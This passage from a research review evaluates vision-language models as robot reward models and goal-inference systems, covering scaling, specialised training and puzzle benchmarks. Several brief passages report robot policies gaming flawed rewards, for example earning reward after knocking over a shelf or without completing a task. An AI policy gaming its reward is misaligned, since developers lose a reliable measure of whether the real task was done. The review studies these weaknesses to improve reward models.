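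Live monitoring is harder. If a program stopped the robot whenever GPT-6.1 Sol reported a drop in progress between two images, about two-thirds of the stops would be false alarms, and the program would miss nearly two-thirds of the real drops. It would be least likely to stop a robot that was smoothly putting objects in the wrong place.

Current scores from vision-language models are a weak basis for rewarding every step of a robot's attempt. A policy could keep its reward after knocking over a shelf, or earn more by releasing an object into the wrong basket. Liang and colleagues conclude that no model they tested is ready for this use, which requires a score that falls whenever the robot loses progress or breaks the instruction, and a model that can detect when the result isn't visible.

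## Whether size or special training helps on unfamiliar tasks

A developer who finds current scores too unreliable can switch to a larger VLM or train one on robot recordings. Both options have worked in some tests and failed in others. The reasons matter most to someone with a new robot or task, because they have few labelled recordings to check the result against.

### Size in the robot benchmarks

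FailBench includes the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL in three sizes. Its mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.53 with 2 billion parameters to 0.65 with 4 billion and 0.69 with 8 billion. The results of Navasardyan and colleagues for single sources show that the gain was very uneven:

| Balanced accuracy of Qwen3-VL | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks with staged failures | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
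| Moving items between bins | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Kitchen-style tasks with deliberate mistakes | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Assembling and disassembling parts | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

On the assembly recordings, the largest of the three was no better than guessing.

RRM-Bench-1K gives a less encouraging picture for specialised reward models. "Scale alone does not close the gaps", Liang and colleagues write, because the larger version of a specialised model scores much like the smaller one. The table shows how well four such series noticed falls in progress (F1) and ranked finished attempts (Kendall's tau), with Anthropic's three Claude 5.5 models for comparison:

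| Models, from small to large | F1 on falls | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| VLAC, 2 and 8 billion | 0.171, 0.169 | 0.093, 0.120 |
| Robo-Dopamine, 3 and 8 billion | 0.202, 0.211 | 0.113, 0.263 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 4 and 8 billion | 0.242, 0.226 | 0.311, 0.280 |
| RynnValue, 4 and 8 billion | 0.235, 0.236 | 0.419, 0.390 |
| Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, sequence questions | 0.122, 0.184, 0.354 | 0.332, 0.559, 0.646 |

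Claude also improved on pair questions, where Macro-F1 rose from 0.509 for Haiku to 0.553 for Sonnet and 0.603 for Opus. But Sonnet's F1 on falls (0.206) was slightly lower than Haiku's (0.221). Sonnet's higher average came from fewer false alarms while the robot was making progress. Only Opus did clearly better on falls, with an F1 of 0.294.

The Claude models can't isolate the effect of size, because Anthropic doesn't publish their parameter counts and may train them differently. General models may have gained more from size than specialised ones because of how they are trained. Two versions of a specialised model probably learn from much the same robot recordings, so if those recordings rarely show an object in the wrong place, the larger version also lacks those examples. A larger general model usually has better vision and language skills from its earlier training. The smallest Qwen3-VL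 also had the most room to improve, because it scored close to chance.

### Separating size from visual detail

A larger language model can't judge a gap that the image is too coarse to show. *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, which appeared in October 2026, proposes a formula that treats the two limits separately. Its Separable Law is

L(N, R) = e∞ + A/N^α + B/R^β

L is the share of questions a model gets wrong, N is the number of parameters in its language model, and R is the number of visual tokens, the vectors that carry the image into the language model. Increasing N shrinks only the term A/N^α, and increasing R shrinks only B/R^β. The error that would remain if both N and R grew without limit is e∞. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to test results.

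Suppose a model gets 40% of questions wrong, with 10 percentage points coming from the floor, 10 from the size term and 20 from the visual term. An infinitely large language model would still get 30% wrong. Sharper images would help more, provided the model turns them into more tokens.

*Not All Error Yields to Scale* fits the law to 26 models from the InternVL and Qwen families, whose language models have 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four tests that use high-resolution images. It fits each of the 20 combinations of model series and test separately, and together these fits explain about 90% of the variation in error (R² = 0.898) across 650 combinations of model, test and image size. An alternative formula that multiplies the size and token terms had 53% more squared error.

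Excluding fits that gave no usable estimate, the typical value of α was 0.19 for InternVL and 0.59 for Qwen. Doubling the language model's size therefore multiplies the size term by about 0.88 for InternVL and 0.66 for Qwen. The visual term differed even more between the two families, because a larger image produces many more tokens in Qwen models but only slightly more in InternVL.

On many questions, models benefited little from either kind of growth. In 30.7% of the 19,890 pairs of question and model series, average accuracy across all sizes stayed below 20%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In this group, going from the cheapest quarter of configurations to the most expensive raised the probability of the correct answer by only 0.014 on average, compared with 0.239 for questions of medium difficulty. This small average combines gains and losses, since the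 probability rose by more than 0.05 in 32% of these pairs and fell by more than 0.05 in 28%.

The skill a question required explained 37% of the variation in the fitted floors, while the type of scene explained only 8%. Most floors for reading text and identifying objects were close to zero, but the floor for reasoning about aerial scenes was 0.78. This resembles the difference between bins and assembly in FailBench. However, the law comes from multiple-choice questions about still images, and nobody has fitted it to robot recordings.

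Estimating a minimum error by extrapolation is also risky. The Qwen3-VL errors in FailBench were 0.47, 0.35 and 0.31, so the second doubling removed a third as much error as the first. If each further doubling removed a third as much as the one before, the error would level off at about 0.29. But Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, had an error of 0.25 on the same benchmark, so a minimum estimated from one model series needn't apply to another.

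### When the larger model does worse

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for inverse scaling, in which a larger model does worse than a smaller one from the same family. They gave 19 models from four families the same 29,386 questions from eight established benchmarks. For each pair of models in a family and each type of question, they counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and subtracted those that only the larger one got right. A difference of at least five, on at least 20 questions, counted as a case of inverse scaling.

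They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The rate was highest, at 14.4%, on BLINK, a test of visual perception in which many questions involve several images. On its jigsaw questions, the version of Qwen3-VL with 4 billion parameters answered 84% correctly, while the version with 30 billion answered only 60% correctly. The larger model uses 3 billion of its parameters at a time, but a version that uses all of its 32 billion scored 62%.

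Some of the 375 cases are probably due to chance. A lead of five questions out of 20 is small, and only 133 cases had a p-value below 0.05, even before correction for the thousands of comparisons. However, 13 question types produced cases in at least three of the four families, which is harder to attribute to chance. Saxena and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not hold for models that reason before they answer.

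For a reward model, this loss is most worrying on BLINK, because judging a robot often means comparing images taken at different times or from different cameras. A developer who compares model sizes on a general benchmark could miss a loss in that skill.

### Reward models for generated images and videos

Developers also use VLMs as reward models for image and video generators. Three such projects compared reward models of several sizes, which robotics studies seldom do.

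Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, reward an image generator when a VLM finds the generator's instructions a likely description of the image. The reward is the average log-probability of the instruction's words:

R = (1/n) Σₜ log p(cₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁, x, q)

where x is the image, q is a fixed request to describe it, and c₁ to cₙ are the n words or word pieces of the instruction. They trained the generator Z-Image with rewards from Qwen3-VL, using either 8 or 32 billion parameters. Another VLM then compared the new images with those of the original generator. Wins exceeded losses by 18.3 percentage points with the smaller reward model and 26.8 with the larger. The larger model also led on three of four public measures, but the smaller one led slightly on the fourth.

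Some of the larger model's advantage may come from having written the captions that served as instructions in training, rather than from its size. Liu and colleagues recommend using the same VLM for captions and rewards.

The form of the output mattered more than model size, as a small model with finely graded output was a much better reward than a model four times its size with coarse output. When the larger, 32-billion-parameter model wrote a score, the generator trained on those scores did worse than the original, with losses exceeding wins by 3.3 points. The VLM often gave the same score to every image made from one instruction, which left the generator no differences to learn from.

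Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, provide the most direct evidence on unfamiliar material. They trained reward models on videos that people had marked as pass or fail, then tested them on similar videos and on videos from other generators:

| Accuracy | 1 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and deformed subjects, familiar videos | 76.3% | 78.5% | 78.6% |
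| Physics and deformed subjects, unfamiliar videos | 77.7% | 81.4% | 81.7% |
| Match with the text, familiar videos | 77.5% | 79.0% | 78.8% |
| Match with the text, unfamiliar videos | 58.5% | 63.5% | 65.3% |

Increasing model size from 1 to 8 billion parameters helped more on unfamiliar videos than on familiar ones. Beyond 8 billion, most of the gains faded, although scores for matching unfamiliar videos with text still rose by nearly two points. Lian and colleagues suspect that the largest model needed more training data. Its average scores for good and bad unfamiliar videos were closer together than the 8-billion-parameter model's.

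They also found that the method used to turn a model's internal vectors into a score could reduce accuracy far more. For matching unfamiliar videos with text, accuracy was 60% with their design but 31% when the score was the probability of "yes", because many videos then got identical scores. With Qwen2-VL as the base model, however, scoring by the probability of "yes" gave 55% accuracy, about one point below their design, so the method doesn't always perform so poorly.

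Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, take the opposite position on what a reward model should output. Their reward is the probability that a VLM answers "yes" when asked whether one image is better than another. They argue that this format lets a reward model benefit from size because, unlike a separate scoring layer, it resembles the VLM's original training. They report that larger reward models, across a range of 1 to 26 billion parameters, consistently led to better generated images and videos. Their main method compares two images, while SoliReward scores one video at a time, which may explain why "yes" probabilities worked better for them. The quality of generated images and videos measures a reward model only indirectly, so these results are weaker evidence about accuracy on unfamiliar material.

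### Specialised models against their own base models

To find out what special training adds, researchers can compare a specialised model with the general model it started from. Navasardyan and colleagues did this for all five specialised failure detectors in FailBench, using the same prompt and images for both:

| Mean balanced accuracy | Specialised | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
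| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Every specialised detector scored lower, though Guardian and FailSense were practically level with their base models.

The latest comparison comes from Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*. RoboJev is a success detector with 27 billion parameters, trained on 52,598 attempts from a wide range of real and simulated robots. It receives ten frames, plus the last frame from any other cameras, and returns a probability of success. Chen tested it against its base model with identical images and text:

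| Balanced accuracy (AUROC in brackets) | Base model | RoboJev |
|---|---|---|
| SO-101 arm, 268 attempts | 88.1% (0.979) | 95.2% (0.993) |
| Two untrained tasks among these, 80 attempts | 91.3% (0.978) | 92.5% (0.986) |
| Other laboratories and robots, 459 attempts | 79.4% (0.900) | 78.2% (0.890) |

The SO-101, an inexpensive robot arm, also appears in the training data, and most of RoboJev's gain on this arm came from tasks in that data. On the two tasks left out of training, the difference was a single attempt, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 96.3% with only four frames. In the other laboratories, training did not improve scores, and the small drop could be due to chance.

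The base model's AUROC in the other laboratories rose from 0.880 with four frames to 0.900 with ten, although Chen also changed the prompt. Adding frames may therefore have helped more on unfamiliar robots than adding 52,598 training examples.

### A simple loss on unfamiliar tasks

Special training did help on unfamiliar tasks in a smaller, more controlled study. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) compared six training objectives using the same CLIP-style base model, SigLIP2, and the same 132 expert demonstrations from the simulator Meta-World. They kept three tasks for testing: pressing a button, opening a drawer and opening a door.

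The best objective was also the simplest, a triplet loss. It takes an instruction, an earlier image and a later image from the same demonstration:

L = Σ max(0, S(v, xᵢ) − S(v, xⱼ) + α)

Here v is the vector for the instruction, xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors for the earlier and later images, S is an image's similarity to the instruction, which serves as the reward, and α is a margin (not the exponent in the Separable Law). The sum runs over the examples in a training batch. With a margin of 0.1, similarities of 0.30 for the earlier image and 0.35 for the later one give a loss of 0.05. The loss is zero once the later image's similarity is at least 0.1 higher, so training stops pushing the two similarities apart.

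Roy and colleagues used random and imperfect attempts to test whether each model gave the higher score to the moment with the higher true reward. Average accuracy was 68.9% with the triplet loss, 66.4% with the next-best training objective and 46.9% without training. The 2.5-point lead over the next-best objective is small for a test with three tasks. On expert demonstrations of opening a door, no objective produced scores that reliably followed the order of the frames.

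The comparison suggests that when a new reward model beats older ones, the improvement may come more from its data or base model than from its elaborate loss function. It also shows that training on demonstrations alone can carry over to new tasks. But the new tasks came from the same simulator, and the base model did no better than guessing before training. A VLM that already judges robots fairly well has less room to improve and more existing ability that training could damage.

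### Why the gains often stay at home

Narrow training data may be why special training doesn't carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and Guardian's results fit this explanation well. On the two FailBench sources from its own developers, Guardian scored 0.742 and 0.850, while its base model scored 0.578 and 0.560. On the other eleven sources, Guardian averaged 0.596 and its base model 0.639. But varied training data isn't enough on its own, since RoboJev learned from many sources and still gained nothing in new laboratories.

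A closer match between training and test failures explains more of the gains. Guardian improved more on the source whose failures its developers had made by altering successful recordings. Such alterations can leave traces that a detector learns to recognise instead of the failure itself. RoboJev also improved mainly where the robot, setting and tasks matched its training. This agrees with the earlier evidence that critics improve when they learn from failures like those they will judge, so a high score after such training is weak evidence of how well a critic will judge a different robot.

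The answer format accounts for some of the poor results. RoboFAC, which tends to answer "failure", scored lower than its base model even on recordings from its own dataset (0.533 against 0.683), so unfamiliar data can't explain the gap. Its published accuracy was 80.6%, on a test set where always answering "failure" would score 79.7%.

RoboReward clearly beat its base model at predicting grades on its own test set, but both models scored 0.71 when FailBench reduced the grades for a sample of those recordings to success or failure. Training may have improved RoboReward's use of the grading scale more than its ability to recognise failure. However, the FailBench sample leaves out attempts with a grade of 4, and the training might have helped with those near misses.

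A badly placed threshold may explain another poor result. In Chen's test on other laboratories, Robometer ranked attempts fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.818, but its balanced accuracy was only 59.8% with a threshold of 0.5. A threshold chosen from some local examples could have made its classifications much more accurate. Choosing a new threshold wouldn't give RoboJev an advantage over its base model, because RoboJev's AUROC was no higher.

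The remaining suspect is forgetting, in which new training damages abilities the model already had. Chen provides good evidence of it from a smaller RoboJev with 4 billion parameters. Training leaves the original weights alone and learns an adapter, a set of changes to add to them. Multiplying the adapter by a number below 1 weakens the effect of the training:

| Adapter strength | AUROC, SO-101 arm | AUROC, other laboratories |
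|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.950 | 0.820 |
| 0.5 | 0.978 | 0.792 |
| 0.75 | 0.979 | 0.773 |
| 1 | 0.978 | 0.750 |

Beyond a strength of 0.5, the adapter no longer helped on the familiar arm but kept making the model worse elsewhere.

For the 27-billion-parameter version, Chen added a penalty for moving away from the base model's answers. The loss for each example is

Lᵢ = wᵢ CE(yᵢ, q) + λaᵢ KL(q₀ ‖ q)

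CE is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the correct answer yᵢ, and wᵢ is the weight of the example. KL measures how far the new probabilities q are from the base model's probabilities q₀. If both models give success a probability of 0.8, KL is 0. If the new model gives 0.5 instead, KL is 0.19. The factor λ is 1, and aᵢ is 1 for recordings from research datasets and 0 for the SO-101 and community recordings, where the new model isn't penalized for differing from the base model.

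In other laboratories, AUROC was 0.890 with this penalty and 0.847 without it. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction matches the result from the weakened adapters. The penalty seems to have prevented most of the forgetting without adding any skill on new robots.

Forgetting can explain why a specialised model does worse than its base model, but not why it fails to improve, which is better explained by a mismatch between training and test. A developer may not notice either problem in time. Chen chose the adapter's strength using recordings from sources outside the training data. Full strength passed that check, yet RoboJev had no advantage in the new laboratories.

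## Whether a goal can be inferred from example images

Every evaluator compared so far received a written instruction. Without one, the goal has to be inferred from examples, such as recordings of a person at work. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make the observed behaviour the best choice.

### One demonstration, many rewards

Example images rarely identify a single goal, for reasons set out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A reward that is the same everywhere, such as zero, makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits whatever the agent did. If one reward fits, so does the same reward multiplied by any positive number. Two rewards can also both make the observed behaviour the best choice but differ in other situations.

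Suppose a table holds a red block and a blue ball, and a person puts the red block in a box. At another table, with a red ball and a blue block, the person boxes the blue block. Three possible rewards give these values:

| Object put in the box | Reward for red objects | Reward for blocks | Zero everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red block (chosen over the ball) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue ball | 0 | 0 | 0 |
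| Red ball | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue block (chosen over the ball) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The choice at the first table fits all three rewards. The choice at the second rules out the reward for red objects, because someone who wanted red objects would have taken the ball. The zero reward still fits, and no further demonstration can rule it out. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), researchers often add assumptions until only one reward is left, but another kind of data can also help. For example, if the person says a boxed block is better than an untouched table, the zero reward no longer fits.

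Some ambiguity is harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a robot that only needs a good policy can use any reward with the same best policies as the true one. For example, a robot can learn either "red objects" or "blocks" as its goal if it sees only red blocks and blue balls, but the difference matters once it sees a red ball.

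The table also relies on the person never making mistakes. If the person reached for the red ball and grabbed the block by accident, the counterexample supports the wrong goal. Any behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it, including pursuing it badly.

### Learning from behaviour with known rewards

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, avoid assumptions about how well people act by learning the link between behaviour and reward from labelled tasks. For each training task, they have some recordings of behaviour and a separate set of states with known rewards. One network, f, turns the recordings τ₁ to τₙ into a vector that represents the task. Another, g, takes this vector and a state s and predicts the reward. Training minimises the average of

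(g(s, f(τ₁, …, τₙ)) − r(s))²

where r(s) is the known reward. The behaviour can be clumsy or consist only of gestures, as long as it indicates goals in the same way during training and use.

Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with enough data and a suitable model, the prediction approaches the average of the possible rewards, weighted by their probability given the behaviour. If "red objects" and "blocks" were equally likely after the first table, the predicted reward for putting a red ball in a box would be 0.5. The predicted reward therefore reflects ambiguity in the behaviour, which the method can't remove.

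Experiments with the method used a simulated robot arm and 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 recordings and 10,000 labelled states. In one experiment, the arm in the recordings only reached towards where an object should go and never picked anything up. Policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.822, on a scale where 0 means no closer to the goal than at the start and 1 means at the goal. Policies trained on the true reward scored 0.903, and methods that imitated the recordings scored 0 or less.

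Performance depends heavily on the amount of data. On pick-and-place tasks where the recorded arm circled around a wrong position, the score was 0.78 with the full data but 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each. The inferred reward was also sometimes wrong in regions that the labelled states didn't cover, and a policy could exploit these errors. These networks did not process images, and Schwarzer and colleagues note that visual tasks would need an image encoder.

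### What people usually want

A VLM can start from general knowledge about people instead of thousands of labelled states. In terms of probability,

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a person carries a dirty mug to the sink. The goals "wash the mug" and "hide the mug in the sink" predict this action equally well, so it doesn't favour either. If washing was 99 times as likely as hiding before the action, it still is afterwards. A VLM's training data contain a lot of information about such ordinary purposes, which also makes a reward of zero everywhere an implausible guess. But a VLM that relies on this information will misunderstand a person with an unusual goal until their behaviour clearly differs from what the usual goal would produce.

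IntentQA, a test of questions about people's intentions in videos, gives an idea of how much this prior knowledge helps. In one video, a man points at a screen to guide a child's attention, and the model has to pick the reason from five answers. A GPT model that was given the questions and answer choices but not the videos got 51.55% of the questions right, compared with 20% for guessing.

In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) trained one VLM with 8 billion parameters to propose possible goals and another with 4 billion to select the one that best explains the video. The selecting model scored 85.15% on IntentQA, while people scored 78.49%. However, it had trained on other questions from the same dataset, and the test gave it five answers to choose from, so the score doesn't show whether the system can come up with the right goal by itself.

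IntentVLM's advantage disappears when no answers are supplied. Rahimi and colleagues scored the generated answers by the words they shared with the reference answers. IntentVLM scored 19.2 out of 100, and a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters and no extra training scored 19.8. On a measure of similarity in meaning, IntentVLM scored 34.7 and the Qwen3-VL model 41.0. Such measures can penalise a correct answer for being worded differently, so they don't show how often either model was wrong. But these scores provide no evidence that the two-step method finds intentions better than simply asking the model.

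### Searching for an instruction that fits

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) present Demo2Reward, which combines a VLM's prior knowledge with a few demonstrations. The method starts with a short task description and searches for a more detailed instruction that makes the VLM's judgments of success match human labels. In simulation, the team used only three demonstrations per task but cut each one off at every time step, which gave many clips labeled "not yet done" and some labeled "done".

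The search repeats these steps 100 times:

1. A Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion parameters, the critic, judges the clips using the current instruction.
2. Another VLM receives a labelled demonstration, the critic's error rates and five of its mistakes, and rewrites the instruction.
3. The critic judges the clips again, and the program keeps the new instruction only if it scores higher.

The score is TNR + 0.01 × TPR, where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the critic rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. Rejecting one more percentage point of the unfinished clips therefore raises the score as much as accepting all the finished ones. An instruction that makes the critic reject everything scores 1, close to the maximum of 1.01, and a search that finds such an instruction rarely finds a better one afterwards. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run ten searches and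 keep the best result. Each search takes between 1.5 and 4 hours, but the searches can run in parallel and don't slow policy training.

| Task | False positives, before → after | True positives, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its place | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Put a square nut on a peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

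These rates come from the same clips that guided the search, so they measure how well the instruction fits the demonstrations, not how well it works on new attempts. For the square nut, the score rose from 0.989 to 1.001 even though the critic now missed 93% of successes.

The emphasis is on false positives because they teach a policy the wrong behaviour, whereas missed successes slow its learning. When Gumbsch and colleagues trained a policy on the critic's original success labels for the nut task, the policy collected more and more reward but never completed the task. Policies trained with the new instructions did better than those trained with the original ones on both the can and the square nut. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, they did about as well as policies trained on a hand-written success check.

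Some of the instructions describe a different goal from the one intended. For pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the new instruction requires a small green dot near the spout. For closing a box, one search produced an instruction under which an attempt counts as successful if the gripper has lifted the box and a green dot is visible on top, with no mention of whether the box is closed. Another instruction describes a blue stick as red, an error Gumbsch and colleagues attribute to how the VLM perceives the scene.

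This is an example of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. All the unfinished clips come from successful demonstrations, so any feature that appears only at the end distinguishes finished clips from unfinished ones. A clip of a lifted but open box would have exposed the mistake. The mistake did little harm in the simulator, since policies trained with different instructions for the same task reached similar success rates. On a real table with no green dot, the same instruction could cause every success to be rejected.

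### Rules shown by contrast

Bongard problems, which Mikhail Bongard published in 1970, are designed to provide counterexamples to wrong guesses. Each consists of six drawings that follow a rule and six that don't, and the solver has to put the rule into words. In problem 11, the shapes on one side are elongated and those on the other are compact. A solver who suspects the rule is about size can reject that idea after seeing large shapes on both sides.

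Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, tested recognising a rule separately from finding it. In the recognition task, the model got the correct rule and five labelled drawings from each side, and had to classify the remaining two. In the finding task, it got all twelve drawings and had to state the rule.

They also built a system in which the VLM proposes 12 rules and then tests them, partly by writing programs. For a rule about elongated shapes, a program might measure how close each shape is to a circle and then search for the cut-off that best separates the two sides. If no program classifies at least 90% of the example drawings correctly, the VLM judges them in words instead.

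| | Drawings classified correctly, given the rule | Rules found, out of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 24 |
| GPT-4o with the system | 79.0% | 31 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.5% | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the system | 86.5% | 51 |
| Average person | – | 47 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, since guessing would classify half the drawings correctly but find almost no rules. Still, GPT-4o was only six points behind Claude at applying rules but found little more than half as many rules. With the system, Claude beat the average person, though the best five people found about 63 rules on average.

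Both models are old. The problems have been in print for decades, so the models' training data may have included the solutions. Langenfeld and colleagues checked for this by swapping the two sides in the recognition task, which barely changed accuracy. But a model that had memorised a problem's rule could apply it just as easily with the sides swapped.

### Choosing the next example

A person who is unsure what someone wants can ask about a new case. *Playing ZendoWorld* (July 2026) turns this into a game. A hidden rule, such as "more red pieces than blue", sorts 3D scenes of one to seven blocks, wedges and pyramids. The player sees one scene that follows the rule and one that doesn't, then designs a new scene and predicts its label. If the prediction is correct, the player may guess the rule. After a wrong guess, the player sees a counterexample. The player loses if it hasn't found the rule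 after about 30 scenes.

Three kinds of player relied on a VLM. The first only prompted it for scenes and rules. The second, a Bayesian player, kept a set of possible rules and updated their probabilities. The third had the VLM name the visible features, then searched for a program that combined them into a rule. The best VLM-based players won 35.7% of games over 28 rules. Nineteen people who played with six of those rules won 73.3% of their games. They won at least half the games for every type of rule, while the VLM-based players did worse on complicated rules such as "a pyramid touches an upright piece".

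A player could predict labels well and still fail to find the rule. The Bayesian player with Qwen3.8 predicted 80.7% of labels correctly but won only 15.7% of games, whereas people predicted 53.9% of labels correctly. One likely reason is that the labels of the most useful scenes are the hardest to predict. If a scene fits half of the remaining rules, its label provides one bit of information. If 90% of the rules imply the same label, it provides only 0.47 bits on average.

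The VLM-based players chose scenes that were less informative than random ones. Random scenes provided an average of 0.39 bits of information, compared with 0.25 for the program-search player and less than 0.2 for the other two. A player built specially for the game, which chose scenes to distinguish between the rules that were still possible, reached 0.54. The VLM-based players often repeated earlier scenes. A robot that chose its questions this way would learn less about its user's goal than one that asked questions at random.

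### Misread images and wrong hypotheses

The information measurements used exact written descriptions of the scenes, so poor vision can't explain them. The same change of input also shows how many lost games were due to misread pictures:

| Games won | Images | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, program search | 35.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Bayesian | 27.1% | 22.9% |
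| Gemma 4, prompted | 7.9% | 33.6% |
| Gemma 4, program search | 10.7% | 56.4% |
| Gemma 4, Bayesian | 16.4% | 13.6% |

For Gemma with program search, most of the recoverable losses came from vision errors. The Bayesian player gained nothing from perfect descriptions with either model, so its main weakness was in forming and revising rules. The best VLM-based player lost about 41% of games even when it didn't have to interpret images. GPT-5.6 Terra ran at a low reasoning setting and isn't the strongest current model, so these figures are not an upper limit on performance.

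Individual Bongard problems show the same two kinds of error. Langenfeld and colleagues' system failed on "triangle on top of circle", where the drawings seem hard for the VLM to read. It also failed on "triangle on the concave side of an arc", where the VLM never proposed the right rule, even though VLMs did well on earlier problems about triangles and about concave shapes.

When models get a *ConceptARC* puzzle wrong, they have often already found the rule. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) contains coloured-grid puzzles grouped by concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a transformation in a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. People far outperformed machines when the benchmark appeared. Beger, Yi and colleagues (*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, 2025) tested later models on the same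 puzzles, both as images and as tables of numbers, and asked for the rule along with the answer.

With programming tools, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles when they were given as numbers and 29.2% when they were given as images. People, who saw images, solved 73%. But o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the image puzzles, more than it solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the rule for 23.5% and solved 5.8%. The models often got the grid size wrong, for instance, and so produced a wrong answer from a correct rule. Such errors matter less for a reward model, which has to judge a picture but not produce one. However, the models didn't state the intended rule for most of the image puzzles, possibly because they misread the examples.

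### Correct answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues found the opposite problem when they presented puzzles as numbers instead of images. In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the rarest colours, sorted them by their code numbers and chose the one with the second-smallest number. The answer was correct, but the code numbers are arbitrary, so the rule would fail if someone swapped the colours.

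About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people never saw the code numbers, and their rules were missing or too unclear to classify for about a fifth of their correct answers. Still, the results show that a model can answer correctly without finding the intended rule.

More test cases per rule make such luck less likely. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) presents 1,600 newly generated puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids, all as text. The best open model tested, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93.2% of puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. It did well on "centre" (83%) and badly on "order" (40%), "same or different" (36%) and "count" (33%). There are no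 human scores for comparison.

Some of the failures on the ten-grid test may have occurred because a model inferred the right rule but misapplied it. But having too few examples also seems to have been a large part of the problem, at least for a small model that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch. That model solved all ten grids in 2% of puzzles with three examples per puzzle and in 58.3% with 24, a higher share than any of the large models reached with three. Extra examples rule out more of the unintended rules, as the second table did for the red objects.

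Even a model that has found the right rule may not use it when judging other cases. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, had five leading models write the rule of a grid puzzle as a program and use the rule in four other ways, including judging whether new pairs of grids follow it. The models solved 63% to 89% of familiar puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. Some of this drop is unavoidable because passing five tests is harder than passing one. But when a model wrote a correct program and got another test wrong, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time, so most of these mistakes didn't come from applying a wrong rule consistently.

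Judging new pairs is the task closest to what a reward model does. On 50 new puzzles, the models accepted 47% to 71% of the wrong answers that people had made or designed, and rejected 5% to 23% of the correct ones. GPT-5.4, the most accurate at spotting these errors, accepted none of the wrong answers produced by a deliberately damaged program. A policy in training is more likely to produce near misses than obvious errors, so testing a reward model only on artificial errors could make it look much safer than it is.

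## Whether a goal can be found in an unfamiliar game with no instructions

Bongard problems and ConceptARC puzzles come with examples chosen to show the rule. An unfamiliar game without instructions has no such examples, so the player has to produce evidence by acting. To win, the player must both work out the goal and achieve it. A reward model only has to work out the goal, because it judges play without playing. Game scores depend on winning, so a model can find the goal and still score badly, or win a level while misunderstanding the goal.

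### Naming the goal in Atari games

*Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on seven Atari games in which points are rare. The model was given four frames at a time and a list of the available actions, and was asked which action it would take to beat the game. The prompt didn't mention the goal.

In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o correctly wrote that it should fetch the key, but it couldn't steer its character there and scored 0, compared with 4,753 for people. In Pitfall, it recognised that it had to jump over a pit but kept failing. Sasso and colleagues call this problem a "knowing–doing gap". GPT-4o did much better in Freeway, where the main task is to move up across a road, scoring 21 compared with 29.6 for people.

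However, these games are about 40 years old and well known, so GPT-4o may have remembered their goals instead of working them out from the images. It also had trouble recognizing what was on the screen. In Venture, it failed to identify its own character, a small pink square.

### Games made to be unfamiliar

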